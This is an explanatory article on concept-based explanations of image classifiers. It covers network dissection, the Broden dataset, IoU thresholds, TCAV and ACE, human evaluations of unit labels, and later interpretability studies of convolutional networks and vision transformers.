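# Network dissection and concept-based explanations of image classifiers

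## What is a concept-based explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "police van" or "zebra". Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. Such a network learns by adjusting millions of numerical weights during training, and nobody can tell by reading the weights what it has learned. A concept-based explanation describes what the network has learned in terms of things people recognise in pictures, such as wheels, snow or stripes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines these explanations as ones that relate a model's outputs to the internal representations that encode concepts people understand.

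Two methods did much to shape the field. Network dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, *Network Dissection*, 2017) compares the internal parts of a network with a large collection of labelled images. Automated Concept-based Explanation, or ACE (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, 2019), cuts images into pieces, groups the pieces that the network represents similarly, and scores how much each group matters to a class. It computes the scores with a third method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017).

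### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. It then passes through a series of layers. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the grid. At each position, the filter multiplies its weights by the values underneath, adds the products and a constant, and in most networks replaces a negative total with zero. A high total means the patch fits the pattern in the weights. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to dark round shapes responds to them anywhere in the image.

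The grid of totals from one filter is an activation map. Researchers call the filter a unit, or a channel, and they use "unit" also for a single neuron that gives one number and no map. The filters of the next layer slide over all the maps of the layer before, so later units respond to combinations of what earlier units respond to. Pooling layers shrink the maps along the way, usually by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The network that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) has a design that was common at the time, and its main layers have these sizes:

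| Layer | Units | Output of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 map |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 map |
| conv3 and conv4 | 384 each | 13 × 13 map |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 map |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 map |
| fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 each | one number |

The last row holds two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Each unit in them takes all the numbers in the previous layer as input, and the units are no longer arranged in a grid. A final layer turns their output into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

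If a unit in conv5 responds to wheels, its 13 × 13 map for a side-view photograph of a police van would hold high values in two places near the bottom and low values elsewhere. Enlarging the map and laying it over the photograph shows what the unit responded to. The match is approximate because each cell of a late map depends on a sizeable area of the image. In theory, a cell in pool5 depends on a square 195 pixels wide, but Zhou and colleagues measured an effective width of about 72 pixels by sliding a small patch over many images and recording where it changed the unit's response.

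Nearly all methods that look for concepts in parts of an image rely on this match between places in the map and places in the picture. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that the match does not hold for vision transformers, a newer design.

One can also consider a whole layer at once. For each image, the conv5 layer produces 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 43,264-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Moving the point in a given direction raises or lowers activations in fixed proportions. The simplest directions change a single activation, while others combine many units and may track a property that no single unit tracks. The later layers compute the class scores from the point, so one can move it slightly in some direction and see whether the score for "police van"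 rises or falls.

### One picture or a whole class

Somebody who sees the classifier label a photograph "police van" may want to know which part of the photograph was responsible. An explanation of one prediction is a local explanation, and for images the usual form is a saliency map, an image that is bright where the pixels mattered and dark where they did not. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a simple recipe. Let S(I) be the police-van score of an image I. Close to one particular photograph I₀, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

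S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A pixel's weight is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation used in training, gives all the weights. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute weight among its three colour values. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) measured this sensitivity experimentally by covering parts of an image and recording how the classifier's output changed.

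For the police van, such a map might be bright on the side door and around the front wheel. A global explanation goes beyond one picture to cover a class, a part of the network or the whole network. Ghorbani and colleagues produced one for Inception-V3, a widely used network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. The tyres and the police logo mattered to the class "police van", and the asphalt did not, although nearly every picture of a police van contains it.

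A few thousand saliency maps don't directly add up to a statement like that. The pixel that lies on the logo in one photograph may lie on the sky in the next, so an average over many maps is mostly blur. Even within one photograph, a bright patch on the door shows which place mattered, but not whether it was the logo, the lettering or the white paint that counted. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) points out that a saliency map combines all the channels at a position, which loses the information about which detectors contributed. The absolute value in the recipe above also removes the sign, so the map does not show whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the class score.

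The weights hold only for the photograph I₀ and images very close to it. Kim and colleagues note that local explanations of two images from the same class can contradict each other. For example, the ears may be brighter in the saliency map of one cat picture than in that of another. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a person has to go through the maps one by one and form an impression. In a test by Kim and colleagues, saliency maps often misled people about what a network had relied on.

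Unlike the regions highlighted in a saliency map, a concept such as "tyre" can be counted across images, because it applies to a tyre of any size, anywhere in the frame. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe this as the difference between where a network looks and what it is looking for.

Global explanations do not have to involve concepts. Simonyan and colleagues also generated, for each class, an artificial image that gives that class a high score. They maximised the score rather than the probability, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The image concerns the class as a whole, but a person still has to work out what it shows. Some concept-based explanations are local. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining transformer models, counts the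 concepts active for a specific input as local explanations.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

The idea that one could find concepts inside a network, as well as impose them from outside, owes much to the 2014 work of Zhou and colleagues. They trained a network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms, bookstores and art galleries. The labels named only the place, not the objects in it, such as beds or lamps.

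One experiment started with photographs that the network classified correctly and repeatedly removed the region whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the image. When the regions were objects outlined by hand, the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, paintings in 81% of the art galleries, and the bookcase in 96% of the bookstores. Objects evidently carried much of the information, but the experiment only measured how changes to the image affected the score, so it doesn't show how the network represents a bed.

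For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 images that activated it most strongly, isolated the regions responsible, and showed them to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To check that the workers were paying attention, the researchers mixed in three images that did not activate the unit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme.

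Among these clearer units, the early layers had more that responded to colours and simple elements, while the late layers had more that responded to objects and scenes. In pool5, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people at different scales or in different activities, and 6 each detected a particular type of lamp. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's objects had fewer units for objects and more for parts of objects. Fifteen of its pool5 units detected dogs, which fits ImageNet's many animal classes.

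The number of units that detect an object correlated with how often the object appears in scene photographs (0.54), and more strongly with how useful it is for telling scenes apart (0.84). The network seems to have developed detectors for the objects that helped it tell scenes apart.

The top 60 images show what activates a unit most strongly but reveal little about its weaker responses, which are far more numerous. Also, 115 of the 256 units in pool5 did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues thought these units might reflect incomplete learning, or a second way of representing scenes through textures and parts. They could not rule out that the network used other representations alongside objects. The procedure was also slow because people had to look at every unit of every network.

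### Concepts and probe datasets

The literature defines "concept" broadly. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), quotes one definition that covers "any abstraction", including ideas as well as colours and objects. A narrower definition is more useful for image classifiers, in which a concept is a property that recurs across images and that people can name or recognise, such as an object, part, material, texture or colour.

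Researchers disagree about whether a concept must have a name. Lee and colleagues assume by default that a concept can be described in language, as with "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". That makes concepts easy to check against labelled images. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives an example that people recognise by sight but have no common name for: the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may well have a unit for such a thing, and a method that works from a list of words will miss it or mislabel it with the closest word on the list. Ghorbani and colleagues don't define concepts, but instead set out three properties that good ones should have.

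Some definitions also require that the model use the concept in its decisions. It is safer to separate representing a concept from using it, because a network can represent asphalt well without relying on it to recognise police vans. Whether the network relies on asphalt has to be tested by experiment.

The police-van classifier's training labels are of little help in looking for concepts, because they identify which pictures show police vans but not where the wheels are. Researchers therefore run the trained network on a probe dataset, a set of images that contain the concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) says that this dataset is typically different from the training data and has concept labels, and that the choice of dataset has depended almost entirely on which ones have such labels. For network dissection, Bau and colleagues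 assembled Broden, which has labels for some 1,200 concepts, many of them marked pixel by pixel. A probe set can be much smaller. Kim and colleagues tested some concepts with 30 pictures each from an image search. ACE needs no concept labels, and its probe images are ordinary pictures of the class under study.

### Three ways to connect concepts with a network

Network dissection replaces Zhou and colleagues' workers with image regions that people have labelled in advance. It compares each unit's most active regions across the probe dataset with the labelled regions for every concept, then gives the unit the label that overlaps best, provided the overlap, measured by intersection over union, is large enough. Applied to the police-van classifier, it might label one unit in a late layer as a wheel detector and another as a window detector. Poeta and colleagues call this a node-concept association.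 It describes the inside of the network but doesn't by itself show whether the wheel unit affects the label "police van". Network dissection also assumes that concepts are represented by single units.

Methods that match concepts to directions in a layer's activation space allow a concept to be spread over any number of units. In TCAV, someone who suspects that wheels matter collects pictures of wheels and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction that separates the two sets. For each photograph of a police van, one can calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the police-van score. Together, these results describe the class as a whole. According to Lee and colleagues, directions capture the distributed way networks store information better than single units do. However, TCAV tests only the concepts that someone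 has thought of, so it will miss the logo if nobody suspects that it matters.

ACE finds concepts itself instead of starting from a list. It cuts photographs of a class, such as police vans, into pieces and groups the pieces that lie close together in activation space, so that tyres end up in one group and patches of asphalt in another. It then treats each group as a set of examples of a concept and computes its TCAV score for the class. This can reveal concepts that no one would have proposed, but some groups may make no sense to anybody. Even a good group has no name until a person looks at the pieces and decides that they are tyres, for example.

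## How does network dissection decide what a unit detects?

Network dissection treats each convolutional unit as a crude segmentation program, one that marks which pixels of an image belong to some kind of thing. It scores how well the unit does this for every labelled concept, although the unit was never trained to do so. Bau and colleagues compare the procedure to how neuroscientists study biological neurons, by presenting many known things and recording the response. Here the known things come from the Broden dataset.

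### The Broden dataset

Broden is short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau and colleagues made it by merging five existing collections of labelled images: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. University of Cambridge course slides put the total at 63,305 images. The concepts fall into six categories:

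| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | A label applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | generated by program | 59,250 | pixels |

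The counts in the table add up to 1,376, but the researchers report 1,197 concepts, probably because some words belong to more than one category. According to *BrodenHandle*, Continental's documentation for a program that reads the dataset, one label may have samples in several categories. For example, "skyscraper" names both an object and a kind of scene.

The five collections used different vocabularies, so the researchers had to reconcile them. They reduced every label to an English word and merged synonyms, ignoring distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

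Not every image is labelled for every category. A photograph from the texture collection has a texture label and colour names, but nobody has outlined the objects in it. It may contain a wheel even if it has no "wheel" label, and the scoring has to allow for this.

### From activation map to label

Network dissection uses only forward passes, with no training or gradients, so the network's weights stay fixed. It starts by running every image in Broden through the network and keeping each unit's activation map, written Aₖ(x) for unit k and image x.

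It then sets a threshold for each unit. It pools all of unit k's activations, from every position in every image, and finds the value Tₖ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

A unit with a 13 × 13 map produces about 10.7 million activations across 63,305 images, and about 53,000 of them exceed the threshold. That is less than one position per image on average, and many images will have none because strong responses tend to cluster.

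Some units produce much larger activations than others. Giving each unit its own threshold makes them comparable, because every unit is then "on" for the same share of positions. It also means that every unit is on somewhere, even if it responds to nothing in particular.

A 13 × 13 map is far coarser than the labels, so the method enlarges it to the size of the label mask using bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring cells with weighted averages. The method places each cell's value at the centre of the image area that the cell depends on. Pixels whose values reach Tₖ count as on, and the rest count as off. The resulting binary mask Mₖ(x) can be laid over L꜀(x), the mask of pixels labelled with concept c.

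The score for the pair is the intersection over union across the whole dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The vertical bars denote pixel counts, and both sums run over images, so the score is a ratio of two totals rather than an average of per-image ratios. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. Without this rule, a wheel unit would score lower for responding to wheels in texture photographs, where nobody had outlined them.

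Scoring each unit in a 256-unit layer against 1,197 concepts produces more than 300,000 scores. The researchers match each unit with its highest-scoring concept and call the unit a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04. A unit may pass this cut-off for several concepts, but they count it as a detector only for the highest-scoring one.

Network dissection summarizes a layer by counting the distinct concepts that at least one unit detects, called unique detectors. Counting units instead would give a layer a higher score even if many of its units detected the same concept. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba found 774 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of one large network, but these covered only 84 kinds of object.

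The researchers published their results for one layer as MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. It lists the best label and score for every conv5 unit in AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network, after training on photographs of places. Six units share the label "tree", and "grass" and "grid" have five each. The count of 61 depends partly on how finely Broden divides concepts. "Dotted" and "polka-dotted" count as two concepts, as do "water" and "sea", and "skyscraper" counts once as an object and once as a scene.

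### A worked example

Suppose that a unit might detect wheels and that the dataset has only three images. The areas below are in thousands of pixels:

| Image | Unit is on | Labelled "wheel" | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The IoU is 20/100 = 0.20, five times the cut-off, so the unit would count as a wheel detector unless another concept scored higher. However, only half of the unit's active area lies on wheels, and that half covers only a quarter of the wheel area. IoU falls both when the unit responds where there is no wheel, as in image 2, and when it misses a wheel, as in image 3.

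Calculating the IoU for each image and averaging the results would give 0.11, because images 2 and 3 would each score zero and count as much as image 1. In the dataset-wide version, an image counts for more when the areas being compared are larger, so a close-up of a tyre can outweigh many distant cars.

If image 2 came from the texture collection and had no part labels, it would drop out of the sums, and the IoU would rise to 20/90, or about 0.22, even though the unit had not changed.

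### What the 0.5% threshold rules out

Because every unit is on for the same small share of positions, there is a limit to how well it can match a concept of a given size. Let t be the share of all pixels for which the unit is on, and q the share that the concept covers. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of these two shares, and the union can be no smaller than the larger one, so:

IoU ≤ min(t, q) / max(t, q)

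With t = 0.005, the highest possible scores are:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

If sky covered a quarter of all pixels, a unit that was on only in the sky would still score no more than 0.02, because the threshold lets it mark just a fiftieth of the sky. With a cut-off of 0.04, only concepts that cover between about 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels can pass. Within that range, two units that are equally good at detecting their concepts can have very different scores if one detects something small and the other something large.

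These limits are approximate. The published sums use only the images labelled for the concept's category, and a unit may be on for more or less than 0.5% of those images' pixels. For example, if a unit is on for 2% of the pixels in the texture photographs, both limits for textures are four times as high. Enlarging the maps also slightly changes the share of pixels that are on, since the method sets the threshold on the small maps and applies it to the enlarged ones.

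For colours, the limits should be nearly exact, because every pixel in Broden has a colour name. The pixels are divided among eleven colours, so the average colour covers about 9% of them, and no unit can score above roughly 0.055 on a colour that common. In MIT CSAIL's list, the only colour that passes is red, at 0.08. The one unit whose best label is "white" scores 0.01. White may be too common to pass, or conv5 may have no unit that picks it out, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

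The threshold also affects which labels units receive. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) varied the threshold for 100 units, using an extension of network dissection that joins concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". When they counted a wider range of activations as on, colours made up more of the labels and objects made up fewer. They ruled out the size of the labelled regions as the explanation, because colour and object regions have similar areas on average. They concluded that a unit recognises different concepts at different levels of activation.

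Their argument from area is incomplete, though. The limit derived above depends on a concept's share of the whole dataset, which is determined by how many images contain it as well as its area in each. In Broden, the average colour occurs in 59,250 images and the average object in 491. A wider threshold raises the limit for common concepts and lowers it for rare ones, which would shift the labels in the direction La Rosa and colleagues observed. Both explanations may be partly right.

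Masking experiments give more direct evidence that the weaker activations matter. Researchers sorted activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and masked one band at a time. This changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, depending on the band. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations, the usual threshold, changed 12.9%. A network dissection label describes a unit's strongest activations, but the network also uses the weaker ones.

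### How much overlap is enough?

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 looks low. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain the choice, and that even the best examples they show reach only about 0.30. The highest is 0.293, for a train detector.

Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks the same. A stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, which was the main purpose of their paper, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular unit detects trees.

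The exact cut-off matters a good deal for single units because many scores lie close to it. In MIT CSAIL's list, 14 of the 99 detectors have scores that round to 0.04, and another ten units round to 0.04 but fall just below the cut-off. Only 17 of the 256 units reach 0.10. La Rosa and colleagues found similar scores in random samples of 50 units from several other networks, where the average IoU of the best label was between 0.03 and 0.05.

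Still, a low IoU can be far above chance. If a unit's active pixels were scattered at random over the dataset, the overlap would be t × q, and the expected IoU could not exceed t, or 0.005, however common the concept was. A score of 0.04 is at least eight times that. IoU is also a strict measure. When the active and labelled regions have the same total area, an IoU of 0.30 means that they share 46% of that area, and an IoU of 0.04 means that they share about 8%.

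So a score just above the cut-off is decent evidence that the unit and the concept are related. But the concept may still be a poor description of the unit, since most of the unit's strongest responses could be to something else.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the quality of the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the test in the most detail. The researchers used AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of place and, for comparison, phrases that people had written in the 2014 study of scene classifiers. Each unit had phrases from three people, and the researchers took the most common one or, if the three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. Other raters then judged whether that description was valid, and the units that passed counted as interpretable.

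In the main test, raters saw a word or phrase and 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted. They answered yes or no to whether the word or phrase described most of the highlighted regions. The researchers presented the human descriptions and network dissection labels in random order, without telling raters which was which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions judged descriptive | Network dissection labels judged descriptive |
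|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method came closest to the human descriptions in conv2 and conv5, and it did by far the worst in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result in conv1, the lowest layer, to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures describe well only a minority of the units there.

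Acceptance rates also differed between categories. In conv5, the raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, where they accepted 96% of the human descriptions. For scene units, they accepted slightly more of the method's labels (86%) than of the human descriptions (81%). There were only 23 texture units and 21 scene units, so a few votes could noticeably change the percentages for those categories.

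Some of the disagreements are easy to understand because both descriptions might fit the same patches. The method labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, it assigned "sky" to a unit that people had described as "blue". The method assigns the concept that overlaps best with the unit's active regions in Broden, and this may be an object that tends to have the colour or pattern the unit responds to.

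The test somewhat favoured the method in two ways. It excluded the units that people could not interpret, 62 of the 256 in conv5. Raters also saw only each unit's strongest responses, which are the same responses that network dissection uses to choose the label.

Bau and colleagues also warn that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate descriptions of neurons, lists the same limitation. A low score may therefore mean that the unit responds to nothing people would recognise, to something Broden lacks, or to something too common or too rare to reach the cut-off.

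### The 2020 revision

With hand-drawn labels, the method works only on images that somebody has already labelled. In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced these labels with the output of a segmentation model, a separate neural network trained on the ADE collection to mark objects, parts and materials. They still took colour names from the pixel values. Because such a model can label any photograph, they no longer needed Broden. For a network trained on photographs of 365 kinds of place, they used other photographs from the same collection, which they had held back from training.

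They kept the cut-off at 0.04 but raised the share of activations that count as on from 0.5% to 1%. By the same arithmetic as before, this moves the limits, so that concepts covering between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels can pass. The limits also become more exact, because the model labels every image for every concept and no image has to drop out of the sums. The formula looks different in the 2020 paper, which writes IoU as a ratio of two probabilities:

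IoU(u, c) = P(concept c is present and unit u is on) / P(concept c is present or unit u is on)

Each probability is over all positions in all images, so the meaning is the same as before.

The vocabulary grew from 1,197 to 1,825 concepts, but nearly three quarters of the new list consists of halves of objects. The researchers gave each of the 335 object classes four extra "parts", the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object, which account for 1,340 concepts. With these additions, a unit that responds only to the tops of buildings can now get its own label.

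The main drawback of the revised score is that it compares a unit with the segmentation model's predictions, which are often wrong. Measured against human labels, the model has a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that marked every airplane perfectly would score only as high as the model's own IoU on airplanes, because the model's mistakes would count against the unit.

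A network trained specifically to outline objects averages about 0.23, so 0.10 is not a bad score for a unit that was not trained to outline anything. The comparison is loose, because the network's figure is an average over hundreds of classes, while each unit's score covers only its best one.

A unit can be a useful detector despite a low IoU. In the 2020 paper, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer has the label "airplane" and an IoU of 9.0%. The researchers tested it on ImageNet, which had not been used to train the network. They predicted an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation in a picture passed a fixed value. This rule told airliners and warplanes apart from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The unit is evidently much better at detecting that an airplane is present than at marking its outline, which is all that IoU measures.

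The revised vocabulary also lacks Broden's scenes and textures. Of the 99 detectors in MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet, 36 have texture labels such as "grid", "chequered" and "swirly". With the 2020 vocabulary, those units would get a label only if they matched an object, part, material or colour.

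## What did dissection find, and does the classifier use the units it labels?

In 2017 Bau and colleagues ran network dissection on networks that differed in depth, training images and training task, and compared the number of unique detectors in their layers. These counts describe what a layer represents, but they do not show whether the classifier relies on the units. Researchers have mostly tested this by switching units off and measuring what the network can no longer do.

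### From colours to objects

In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in conv1 and conv2, and more objects and parts in conv5. The order was the same whether the network had learned to classify places or ImageNet's objects. The 2014 study of scene classifiers had found the same order by asking people. In the longer paper on network dissection, Zhou and colleagues give the number of interpretable units of each kind in the places network:

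| Layer | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours account for 63% of these units in conv1 and 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The share of textures is less certain. Texture units make up 12% of the interpretable conv5 units in this table, but 36 of the 99 detectors in MIT CSAIL's conv5 list have texture labels. Part of the gap may come from units like the one the method labelled "chequered" but people called "windows".

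In 2020 Bau and colleagues dissected a VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, that had learned to recognise 365 kinds of place. Units in its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 classes of object, but they matched 25 parts, the most of any layer. Later layers build on the outputs of earlier ones, so one would expect them to match more complex concepts.

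### Architecture and training task

Bau and colleagues compared whole networks using the last convolutional layer of each. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet-161 between ResNet and VGG. Both groups suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 but had fewer detectors.

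The last convolutional layers also differ in width, with 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, so ResNet has eight times as many chances as AlexNet to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio. Greater width tends to raise the raw count but lower the ratio, since many units in a wide layer detect the same thing.

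Bau and colleagues tested width more directly by tripling AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units. The wider network had many more unique detectors, although its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. The researchers also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, so width was not the only change.

Networks of the same design had more detectors after training on places than after training on ImageNet. A photograph of a place usually contains several objects, so detecting each one may help the network. The researchers also dissected ten AlexNet-style networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as colouring grey images, solving image puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

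The training task influenced which concepts the units detected. The colouring network, whose input images had no colour, had almost no colour detectors, and the sound network had detectors for cars and heads. A small ResNet that Zhou and colleagues trained to write captions had many object detectors, probably because captions name objects.

To test whether networks with more detectors are more useful, Bau and colleagues also reused each network's last convolutional layer for a new task, recognising 40 kinds of human action. They found that accuracy rose with the number of object detectors. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) suggest that this correlation could instead come from differences in the networks' depth or total number of units. The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, was also an exception to the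 trend, because it had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on places.

### What changes during training

Some of the 2017 comparisons varied only how an AlexNet was trained, keeping the architecture and images fixed. Three repeat runs from different random starting weights produced similar numbers of detectors and about 50.0% accuracy. Without dropout, a technique that silences random units during training, the network had more texture detectors, fewer object detectors and 49.2% accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. The researchers suspect that rescaling makes it easier for training to mix concepts across units.

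Training ran for 300,000 steps of 256 images each. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 steps, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. The layer as a whole did not go through a texture stage first, but some units changed what they detected, one from roads to cars and another from roads to airplanes.

Some units also changed what they detected when Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept similar in shape, texture, colour or type of object, and only 8 switched to one with no clear resemblance to the old. One unit that had detected white dogs began detecting waterfalls.

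### Newer networks

All these architectures date from 2012 to 2016 and are now mainly of historical interest. Training sets have since become much larger, and many vision models are now transformers, in which each image patch can use information from every other patch, starting at the first layer.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether units had become easier to understand as models grew. They used human judgements instead of labelled concepts. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

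The researchers tested 767 units from nine models, with 30 people for each unit. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. When the examples were photographs, people were right roughly 80% of the time, and larger models or training sets did not improve this. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the test, although most differences between models were not statistically significant.

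That 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one test image was among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. When the researchers repeated the test on two models using slightly less extreme images, performance dropped sharply. People had evidently learned what activates a unit most strongly but not much about its ordinary behaviour. Network dissection's labels have the same limit because they also depend on the strongest activations.

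These results are compatible with the 2017 ranking because the two studies measured different things. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts in one late layer. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people could predict units' responses, on average, across units sampled from many layers. A large network can have more distinct concepts without having a higher share of interpretable units.

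Tests with people are expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images look. The program's scores for single units correlated with the human scores at 0.80. The researchers then used it to pick units that should be especially easy or hard to interpret, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

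They scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and GoogLeNet ranked highest. Model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, but more accurate models tended to score lower (correlation between −0.5 and −0.6). Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the AlexNet experiment.

A ResNet-50 that the researchers followed through training scored highest, at about 0.93, after its first pass through the images. Its score then fell as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. In the 2017 AlexNet, object detectors were only beginning to appear this early in training. Training may therefore give a network a richer set of concepts while making the average unit harder to understand.

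Unlike these two studies, *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) identifies the concepts that units detect. It examines four vision transformers, each with 12 blocks and 768 units per block, using CLIP-Dissect, a tool that needs no labelled regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find which of 20,000 common English words best fits the images that most activate a unit.

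In transformers, concepts appeared in much the same order as in convolutional networks. Colours were the largest category in the first block, where 19 units of one transformer had the label "green", but had almost vanished by the last block. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. Early blocks had fewer than 100 distinct concepts, and late blocks had about twice as many. A transformer's design doesn't require it to start with simple features, so the order probably reflects something about image recognition itself.

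The training task also affected which concepts the units responded to. About a quarter of the labelled units in the late blocks of CLIP's own image network responded to activities such as sports, which captions often mention. In a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images, almost half of the labelled middle units responded to textures and materials. But DINOv2, another transformer trained without human labels, had many late units for objects, animals and plants. The shortage of object detectors that Bau and colleagues found in self-supervised networks therefore doesn't apply to all networks trained without labels.

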